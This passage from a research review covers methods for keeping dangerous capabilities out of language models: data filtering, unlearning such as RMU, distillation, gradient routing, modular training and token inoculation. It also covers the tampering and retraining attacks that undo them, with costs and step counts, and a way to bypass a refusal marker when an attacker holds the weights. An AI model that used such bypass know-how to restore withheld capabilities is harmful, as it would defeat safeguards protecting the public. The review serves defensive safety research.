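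Disinformation works similarly. They cite research finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a propagandist by accurately summarising news stories, to which the propagandist then added a misleading frame. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A pocket calculator arguably comes close, but few people would accept one in place of a laptop.

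The view has older roots in system safety, the branch of engineering behind Dobbe's advice to draw the system's boundary wider than the model.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions themselves. They accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, and they say aligning models is not useless.

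Separating hazard from risk resolves part of the dispute. The ability to write exploits can be a property of a model even though the harm it causes depends on who uses the model and how quickly others repair their software. Narayanan and Kapoor show that risk depends on context, whereas inherently safer design is about the hazard.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing argument is also aimed at refusals, which require the model to tell good requests from bad ones without knowing the context. Removing a capability requires no such judgment, but every legitimate user loses it along with the criminals. That loss would be absurd for email, but Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of nude images shows that it can be acceptable. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, then corrected themselves because a model can't know who has consented. They still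 call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile tradeoff, and many developers make it.

Their risk estimates need updating. In 2024 they rated the added risk from open models that automatically detect software flaws as low. By June 2026, Epoch AI thought that if Mythos-level skills became widely available, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

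### Four capabilities

Removing a capability takes it from everyone and can damage related abilities, so a developer has to ask how many legitimate users need it and how much it overlaps with other abilities. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the cases above.

| Capability | Legitimate need | Shared competence | Prospects for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed knowledge of particular dangerous pathogens | Low: mainly specialist laboratories | Low for the facts, high for laboratory technique | Good for the facts |
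| Making realistic nude images | Low to moderate: some artists and medical illustrators | Moderate: drawing faces and bodies | Fair, if the developer gives up all nudity |
| Writing software exploits | Moderate: security testers and people checking whether a flaw is real | High: programming, reasoning and long tasks | Poor |
| Writing persuasive emails | Very high | Almost total | None |

Exploit writing is the hardest to classify. Most programmers never write an exploit, so it would be a reasonable candidate for removal if only the number of users mattered. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic similarly classes exploit development as "high risk dual use", with some benign uses, and finding flaws as ordinary dual use, with frequent benign uses. It plans to block most requests in the high-risk group on future models for general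 release. Blocking is a guard, and a company might settle for one because exploit writing rates high for shared competence, which means that removing the skill could make the model a worse programmer.

Nude images are a less clear-cut case. A model that draws clothed people well already has much of what it needs to draw nude ones, so someone who obtained the weights might restore the ability with modest training. The developer's customers would still lose little from its removal.

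The pathogen rating is the most favourable to removal, but it applies only to the facts, and a specialist laboratory would need another way to get them. It also depends on a developer being able to leave those facts out of a model without making it worse at the rest of biology, which would have to be tested.

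## Experiments that filter dangerous material out of training data

To test whether data filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model without losing the rest, researchers train two models that differ only in their data. One learns from a full collection of text, and the other learns from the same collection with the dangerous material removed. Filtering is the closest thing in AI to keeping a chemical off the site, because the model is never trained on what the developer leaves out. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that it works well for some kinds of knowledge, but that someone with the weights and the right text can often teach the model that knowledge for about a hundred dollars of computing or less.

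### How a filter works

Feakins and colleagues thought nobody could clean pretraining data completely because it can run to hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter so that the stage that needed more computation processed only a small part of the data.

The first stage of filtering used a list of keywords. To build it, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be used for weapons as well as medicine. A simple program then searched every candidate training document for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went into the training set without further review.

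A paper on how a virus becomes more contagious and a news story about a food recall may both mention pathogens, so a keyword list can't tell them apart. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, including ordinary biology that it should let through. Running the classifier took 0.83 percent of the computing they used to train a model. The whole filtering job took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

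For their strictest filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the final part of pretraining, the keyword list alone removed about 9 percent of documents, while the keyword list and classifier together removed about 5 percent, so much of what the strictest filter removed was probably harmless.

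Developers can't easily tell in advance whether a classifier will work well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions worked best on a set of artificial documents. But when the researchers added that method to their filter as a second check, the resulting model was slightly better at answering dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer may not discover a mistake like this until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

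### What WMDP-Bio measures

The usual proxy test for dangerous biology is WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. One question is about which kind of modified virus is good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist also needs to know. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent.

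O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46 percent on the test without knowing any virology, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore made two stricter versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

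Even the strict versions test only whether a model remembers facts, not whether it could guide someone through the laboratory work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the harder part. If a filtered model scores no better than guessing, the hazard in its weights has shrunk, but the risk of an attack may have fallen much less.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filtered models got as much text as the unfiltered one, with a little repeated to replace what was removed. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version of the test, and about as well as guessing on the version that hides the options. The researchers saw no damage to common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

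Chen and colleagues looked more closely at harmless chemistry and biology, where they expected an overly strict filter to do the most damage. At the setting they chose, they found no significant loss there, or in prose and code. The benefit was also small, with accuracy on WMDP questions falling from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a reduction of a third, because the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. That calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that it is a weak test of a filter.

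Filtering could produce a larger drop in scores in *Deep Ignorance*, because the researchers kept training until the unfiltered model scored above 50 percent. They also tested tamper resistance, which is the amount of further training needed to restore a removed capability or undo a safeguard. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, going through them twice. This took about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind usually failed within several hundred steps.

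Retraining on harmless data matters too, because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the suppression applied after training quickly stopped working, so a company could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. The filtered models did not regain the knowledge, because they contained no suppressed version of it for the fine-tuning to restore.

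The researchers then tried to go beyond filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This did not help much, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers think the text, though wrong, made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

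Filtering keeps a model from learning hazardous material in training, but the model can still use such material when it appears in the prompt. To see how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues used the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers to produce questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer on their own, but did well when the prompt included the abstract.

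A model that can summarise contracts can also summarise a virology paper, and with web search it can fetch the paper too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model, so the model may add little. That is true of an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper or to notice that two papers are related.

Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped the models from using the supplied text. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

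O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving everyone the filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the withheld material. The laboratory that studies viruses to make vaccines would then have the facts it needs, and the material would be kept in one place with a list of who may access it.

### Filtering words instead of documents

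Filtering whole documents can discard a long article because of one unwanted paragraph, or keep that paragraph because the rest of the article is harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they used medicine as the domain to remove. Of the knowledge they wanted to keep, they expected biology to suffer most.

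The researchers' classifier had to judge each token by the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In the more effective version of the method, they replaced every medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the missing token. The classifier still disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and artificially increasing its errors even slightly made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some harmless knowledge.

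The largest of these models, which have 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In written answers to users' health questions, they made claims such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. A model's loss on medical text measures how badly it predicts that text. The slowdown is the amount of computing used to train a filtered model divided by the amount an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, it was about 30 when they filtered whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed tokens.

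Such ratios look more dramatic than the differences in loss behind them, because loss falls slowly as computing grows. In an invented example where ten times as much computing cuts the loss by 11 percent, a slowdown of 30 means a loss about 19 percent higher. A slowdown of 7,000, more than 200 times as large, means a loss about 56 percent higher.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need to reverse the filter. Unlearning removes selected knowledge from a trained model. When Rathi and Radford retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, restoring a token-filtered model took 13 times as many tokens as restoring an unlearned model, while restoring a document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as many. A filtered model has already learned grammar, statistics and a good deal of biology, so teaching it medicine takes far less training than starting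 a new model from scratch.

A model trained without material on a subject might fail to recognise it, and then developers could not train the model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models seem to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text easily, at least when the filter has been thorough.

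### Training against the removed material

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushes the model away from the filtered subject, which filtering alone does not do. It removed medical documents, up to a fifth of all tokens, from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step on the most medical of the removed documents with the training objective reversed, changing the weights so that the model predicted those documents worse.

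They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens for the model with filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, for the model with suppression. The model with suppression lost somewhat more of its biology knowledge than the model with filtering alone, but little of its general ability.

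The absolute numbers are tiny. At the usual three words or so to four tokens, 0.10 million tokens is the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is perhaps twenty novels. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this, and report that the attacks they ran were enough to defeat every method they tried.

Suppression also doesn't fit neatly into the engineers' hierarchy. The filter removes the hazard by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The reversed training steps make that material harder to bring back, which is useful but closer to strengthening a safeguard.

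### Models of genes and proteins

Some developers already filter the training data of models they release. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA as a language model is trained on text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse at predicting them in other proteins.

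Anyone can download these models, so it matters how much computing retraining takes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. After less than one GPU-hour of retraining, the model predicted sequences from a viral species it had never seen as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. This worked because the retraining data included closely related species. Recovery was much weaker when the model was tested on a different genus from those in the retraining data, and in one of the two cases, 2,000 steps of retraining made no significant difference.

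They also tested how well Evo 2 ranked mutations by their measured effect on viruses that infect humans. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement with laboratory measurements, and 0 would mean none. Before retraining, Evo 2 scored 0.034, which its developers had taken as evidence that the exclusion worked. About 29 GPU-hours of retraining raised the score to 0.164, which is still poor but close to that of a protein model trained without any filter. Evo 2 also contained some relevant signals before any retraining, so leaving out the genomes had not removed all of them.

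Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, so nobody knows how it would have performed without the exclusion. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of protein models with and without filtering, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral tasks but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

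The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the data they had removed, and counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. In the most expensive case they measured, recovery took between 12 and 20 hours on a single GPU and cost $47 to $79. The retraining slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

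Most of the performance lost to filtering was on one virus family, the retroviruses, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of the loss in one test of the largest model. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family. Filtering made hardly any difference for some other families, because the models had little knowledge of them even without filtering. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, and they do not claim to know how any of these scores relate to the danger of a real virus.

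### Whether filtering improves with scale

In the medical experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with each increase in size. Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models and by 0.071 in filtered ones. So a filter achieves more in a larger model mainly because that model would have learned more without the filter.

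The evidence is less consistent on whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. In the protein models, recovery took more training as size increased, and a growing share of the original training data. Rathi and Radford saw that share shrink in their language models. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone became slightly easier to undo as models grew from 113 million to 1 billion parameters, with the retraining needed falling from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens. Only the suppression became clearly harder to undo as size increased.

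The trend may not continue in either case. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few documents that slip past the filter, or from a handful of examples in the prompt. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and suggest that the benefits of filtering could shrink again above some model size. The largest language models in these experiments have 6.9 billion parameters and would not compete with commercial systems. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, mention one case in which researchers found filtering ineffective in a larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering failed because the model was large or because the filter was poor.

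### How a filter can be durable and cheap to undo

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a state-of-the-art defence against tampering, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could reverse it in the same models for less than 100 dollars. They base this on O'Brien and colleagues' report that their retraining attacks took 17 hours on two GPUs. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the total for four runs and allow about ten GPU-hours for one run, which costs 50 dollars. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about 170 dollars, which is still too little to be a deterrent.

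"Durable" here means more durable than other safeguards. Thousands of steps are a great improvement on a few hundred, but O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

The two groups also disagree about what the run achieved. O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted throughout, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the run as enough to restore what the filter had removed. More generally, each study uses its own endpoint.

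| Study | Model | What counts as recovery | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Higher scores on questions related to biological weapons | Resistance reported up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1 billion | Predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens after filtering; 2.09 million with suppression |
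| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion | Predicts an unseen viral species as well as harmless DNA | Under 1 GPU-hour |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Matches an unfiltered model of the same size | 12 to 20 GPU-hours in the costliest case |

The tests behind the figures of 0.10 million and 305 million tokens differ as much as the models do, which may explain part of the large gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their standard headings and stock phrases, but this doesn't help it answer a question about a particular experiment. A model may therefore recover on the prediction test long before it knows much medicine.

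The dollar figures all leave out the cost of finding suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the real barrier. Building the WMDP questions and document collections, which are harmless stand-ins, cost more than 200,000 dollars. They estimate that a good collection for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that a dangerous one might be much harder to assemble. As a precaution, they did not publish the documents their filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues accept that an attacker may lack the data for a language model, but they consider the barrier low for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

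A filter can be a serious or a minor obstacle, depending on how scarce the removed material is in that field. The protein models needed examples from a particular viral family to perform well on that family, and did not learn readily from examples of other families. Developers and governments could therefore make filtering harder to reverse by also limiting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses to approved researchers.

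Like a chemical removed from a plant, the filtered knowledge stays out unless someone decides to bring it back. In a plant, the people who can make that decision mostly want the plant to be safe. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can make it, including the people the filter was meant to stop. Filtering means they have to do extra work to restore the knowledge. It protects much better against users who only know how to type questions, and against companies that fine-tune a model for harmless work.

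### Facts and tendencies

Developers have also tried filtering out abusive and otherwise harmful text, with worse results. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) made such a filter the first step of a method for building safety into a model from the start. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both this project and a similar one found that models trained on filtered data, and then trained to behave safely, were sometimes more vulnerable to hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained some of the *Safety Pretraining* models for harmful purposes, the filtered models were not consistently more resistant.

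The researchers behind both projects suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. That can't be the whole explanation, since ignorance of biology made models safer in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it applies to tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request, and not to precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words without ever having seen one, but it can't work out an experiment's measured result if it hasn't read one of the few documents that report it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results so far.

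It also matches the earlier distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Filtering seems to limit the first. A developer who fears that an agent will deceive people can't expect to solve the problem by removing stories about liars from the training data.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the published work that filters hold up best when they remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well when they remove a niche topic. They cite the work on Evo 2 for the second point. This makes it less likely that a developer could durably remove the details of a few dangerous pathogens and keep the rest of biology, because a model trained on the rest of virology has less to learn when someone supplies the missing part. For the filter to hold up, the developer may have to remove more of biology, which would make the model less useful to a vaccine laboratory.

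The protein experiments suggest that a broad filter does not always do much harm to a model's other abilities. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broader filter removed 42 times as many entries. In a 650-million-parameter model, it had 1.6 times the effect on performance with viral proteins and did almost no harm to performance with other proteins. Researchers who work on harmless viruses would lose the most from the broader filter.

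Software exploits are harder to filter out than biological viruses or insults. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which nobody yet knows whether filtering can work. Even if a developer removed every published exploit and hacking manual, the model would still train on bug fixes in ordinary programs, and a fix often reveals the original flaw.

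## Experiments that erase or isolate capabilities inside a model

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can filter the training data only by training again from the start, which costs too much to do often for a large model. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability more cheaply by changing the trained model, but most of the evidence suggests that it suppresses the ability and leaves it recoverable. Researchers have had more success when they plan for removal during training, by making the model store a subject in specific weights that they can later delete.

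### How RMU works

Researchers often compare new safeguards with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Later papers credit RMU to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced the WMDP questions used in the filtering experiments.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers and passes them on. RMU scrambles these internal representations for one subject. The developer collects some forget text, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and some retain text, such as Wikipedia articles on other things, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) sets out, the developer then fine-tunes the model to make two quantities small:

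- forget loss = ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖², averaged over the forget text
- retain loss = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖², averaged over the retain text

*h*(*x*) is the model's representation of a passage *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is the frozen copy's. The vector *u* is a random direction, fixed in advance, and *c* sets how far to push the representation in that direction. Reducing the forget loss gives the later layers much the same noise for every passage about dangerous viruses. Reducing the retain loss keeps the representations of other passages as they were.

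Li and colleagues changed only three neighbouring layers and left the rest of the weights unchanged. The procedure does not locate and delete individual facts.

Li and colleagues still reported impressive scores for a close variant called CUT, which pushes the representations towards those of a novice in the subject instead of in a random direction. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, not far above guessing. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

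They also attacked a larger model with a program that searches automatically for jailbreaks. On one biology question and one hacking question, the program jailbroke the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT did more than mask the knowledge. They wrote that unlearned models have "higher inherent safety" because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has, much as engineers consider an empty tank safer because it has nothing to leak.

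### Hidden or removed

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a way to answer its title question, starting from a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that year instead and ended up with slightly different weights. After true removal, nobody could tell from the weights which year the model had learned.

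To test this, they took facts that a person can't work out from one another, such as the years of several hundred 20th-century events. They made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628, and tested it on 157 others. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't reveal when a bridge opened, so if the retrained model gives the correct date for the bridge, that date must have been in the weights all along.

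Retraining usually brought back the unlearned information. With each of the three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, the model recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining restored the forgotten dates even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the material meant to be kept fell to 25 percent. Practice with the question format doesn't explain the recovery. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored only 31 percent when it was retrained on some of them and tested on the rest.

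Deeb and Roger also explain why Li and colleagues' tests could miss the knowledge. One test was a probe, a simple program for reading the answer from the model's internal representations. RMU scrambles those representations, so a probe can recover little from them, but the information can remain in the weights that produce them.

Their own test has limits too. If a method hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others, so a model could pass the test and still contain the information. The test also works only for separate facts. Nobody can split the ability to program into two unrelated halves, so the test can't show whether a method has removed a skill such as exploit writing.

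When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods were much more robust, with recovery below 35 percent. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A researcher who tests unlearning only on recently added facts will therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining, where a model gets most of its dangerous knowledge.

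Later experiments measured how fast a model regains knowledge when an attacker retrains it on the forgotten subject itself. Models trained on filtered data also relearn with little retraining, so fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was hidden. The useful comparison is with a model that never saw the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with a small model trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model regained its biology knowledge in 50 steps of retraining, while models trained on filtered data took 325 to 350. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models trained on data from which they had already filtered medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge took only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much text as after filtering alone.

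In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the outputs of another that had never seen the unwanted material, which is about as good a target as unlearning by example can have. A few steps of fine-tuning still undid the unlearning. Two models can give the same answers while one contains far more knowledge than the other, and a test of answers alone can't distinguish them.

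So unlearning of this kind looks like elimination but is a guard, like refusal training. It can still be useful in the case Li and colleagues had in mind, where a company keeps its weights private and customers can't retrain the model without its permission. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers of open-weight models can only hope to make the process onerous. Fifty steps of fine-tuning is too few to meet that goal.

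### Copying the model without the knowledge

If the knowledge survives in the old weights, a developer can discard them and train a new model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues unlearned a capability in one model and then trained a student on its outputs, starting from random weights. The student learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted capability.

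Relearning is slower afterwards because the student learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, which don't show the knowledge still hidden inside that model. An attacker therefore has to teach the student the subject, rather than just undo the scrambling as with the unlearned model. By the engineers' standard this is much closer to removal, provided that the developer destroys the unlearned model or keeps it secure.

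Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee, Foote and colleagues propose a shortcut called UNDO. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then trains that copy to imitate the unlearned model. The noise destroys some of what the weights held, and the training restores the parts that show in the outputs. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones for commercial reasons, so some could add an unlearning step with little extra compute.

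The method depends on the first model's outputs containing no useful details about what it was meant to unlearn, because the student may learn any that remain.

### Giving a capability its own place

In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, a method that lets developers decide before training where a model will store its knowledge of a subject. The method blocks some of the weight changes that a training step would normally make, depending on what the training text is about.

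Shilov and colleagues built an improved version. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the weights in these reserved parts changed. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the model normally on everything else. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

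The resulting model took 350 training steps to regain its biology knowledge, as many as a model trained on data from which a strict filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. It needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

The method also handles mislabelled text better than filtering does. If a filter misses a document, the model can learn everything in it. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after they removed the reserved weights, its Spanish was only as good as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. Once the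 labelled stories had made the reserved weights good at Spanish, the unlabelled ones mostly changed those same weights. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

### One training run, several models

Setting the reserved weights to zero gives a developer a second model with almost no extra work, because the earlier version still has the capability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to every layer of the model, one for each subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

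Training on virology text always changes the virology module but changes the shared part of the model only about half the time. The developer then switches on the modules a customer may have and leaves out the rest. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could get virology without nuclear physics. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching on several at once did not make the model worse at any of the subjects.

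A developer using filtering would have to train five models to offer five versions. GRAM produced all five in one run, with a fifth of the training compute. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, its results were close to those of filtering, and the gap between performance on kept and removed subjects widened with size. With only half the text labelled, GRAM removed subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did.

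These results don't show that a capability was fully removed. Roland and colleagues express what is left as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would have been enough to predict the text equally well. In a test on children's stories, the ratio for a topic they had cut out was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. These figures look high because predicting any story depends largely on grammar and common words, which the model needs anyway, so it is hard to tell from them how much a user could still get out of the model. The researchers did not test that directly. They also gave their attacker only about half a million tokens for retraining, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed.

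Whether GRAM eliminates a hazard depends on what the developer does with the modules. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dangerous ones before publishing a model's weights, which would leave the public with something close to a filtered model. A company that keeps all the modules on its servers and switches them on for approved customers has only isolated the hazard. Changing a module's contribution from zero to one fully restores the capability, and anyone who steals the complete set of weights gets the dangerous modules too. Similarly, a plant that moves its phosgene into a separate locked building makes most of its staff safer but still has the same amount on site.

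The method is also hard to apply to a model that already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge within a trained model into removable "experts", sub-networks that the model uses for only some of its text. Blocking adjustments as Shilov and colleagues did was not enough by itself. With the experts removed, the model still answered 68.4 percent of the WMDP questions correctly, because the block keeps new knowledge out of the original weights but doesn't remove what they already hold. Two additional techniques moved much more of the knowledge into the experts, but a separate cleanup step still had to lower accuracy on the biology questions by 30 points or more.

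Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones. They trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, and a model that predicts such papers badly may still be able to write exploits. They also don't know whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

### Marking the knowledge instead

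Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that trying to remove dual-use knowledge is a mistake because dangerous and harmless virology share words, concepts and causes, so suppressing one damages the other. They also argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold.

Their method, token inoculation, continues training an already trained model on biology papers, with a special marker in front of the hazardous sentences. They then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions, so that it learns to give the answer when the marker comes before it and to refuse when the marker is absent. The company never inserts the marker for the public, so the public gets refusals.

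The table gives their results, in percent, for a model with 14 billion parameters. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests, and the last two from questions the model answered in its own words.

| Version of the model | Correct on WMDP biology | Correct on general knowledge and ordinary biology | Hazardous questions where the answer held usable detail | Ordinary virology questions refused |
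|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 | 3.5 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 0 |

The RMU row shows a weakness that multiple-choice tests can't detect. When answering in its own words, the RMU model got 91 percent of the hazardous questions wrong and almost never refused. But a wrong answer can still contain real procedures or quantities. On the 142 most dangerous questions, at least one of three AI judges found such details in 38.7 percent of the RMU model's answers, compared with 8.5 percent for token inoculation. The judges may flag too many answers as dangerous, but they judged both methods the same way.

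Token inoculation still refuses nearly a third of ordinary virology questions, which would be a problem for the vaccine laboratory. The evidence for the theory behind it is suggestive at best. In 24 runs, the researchers varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, and the models that kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54. Rathi and Radford's experiment points the other way, since their model trained with the medical words removed refused medical questions more reliably than one that knew medicine. Their model was much smaller, however, and medicine as a whole may be easier to recognise than the dangerous part of virology.

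In the engineers' terms, this is a guard. The score of 17.9 percent is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers, and it doesn't measure lost knowledge. With the marker in place, the model scored 80.4 percent, slightly more than the original. A customer who types the marker into a question gains nothing, because the model learned to respond to it only at the start of its own answer, where the company's software controls the text. Lee, Han and Yun don't claim to stop attackers who hold the weights. Such an attacker wouldn't need to retrain the model, only to put the marker at the start of its answer.

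## Narrow systems and smaller models as substitutes

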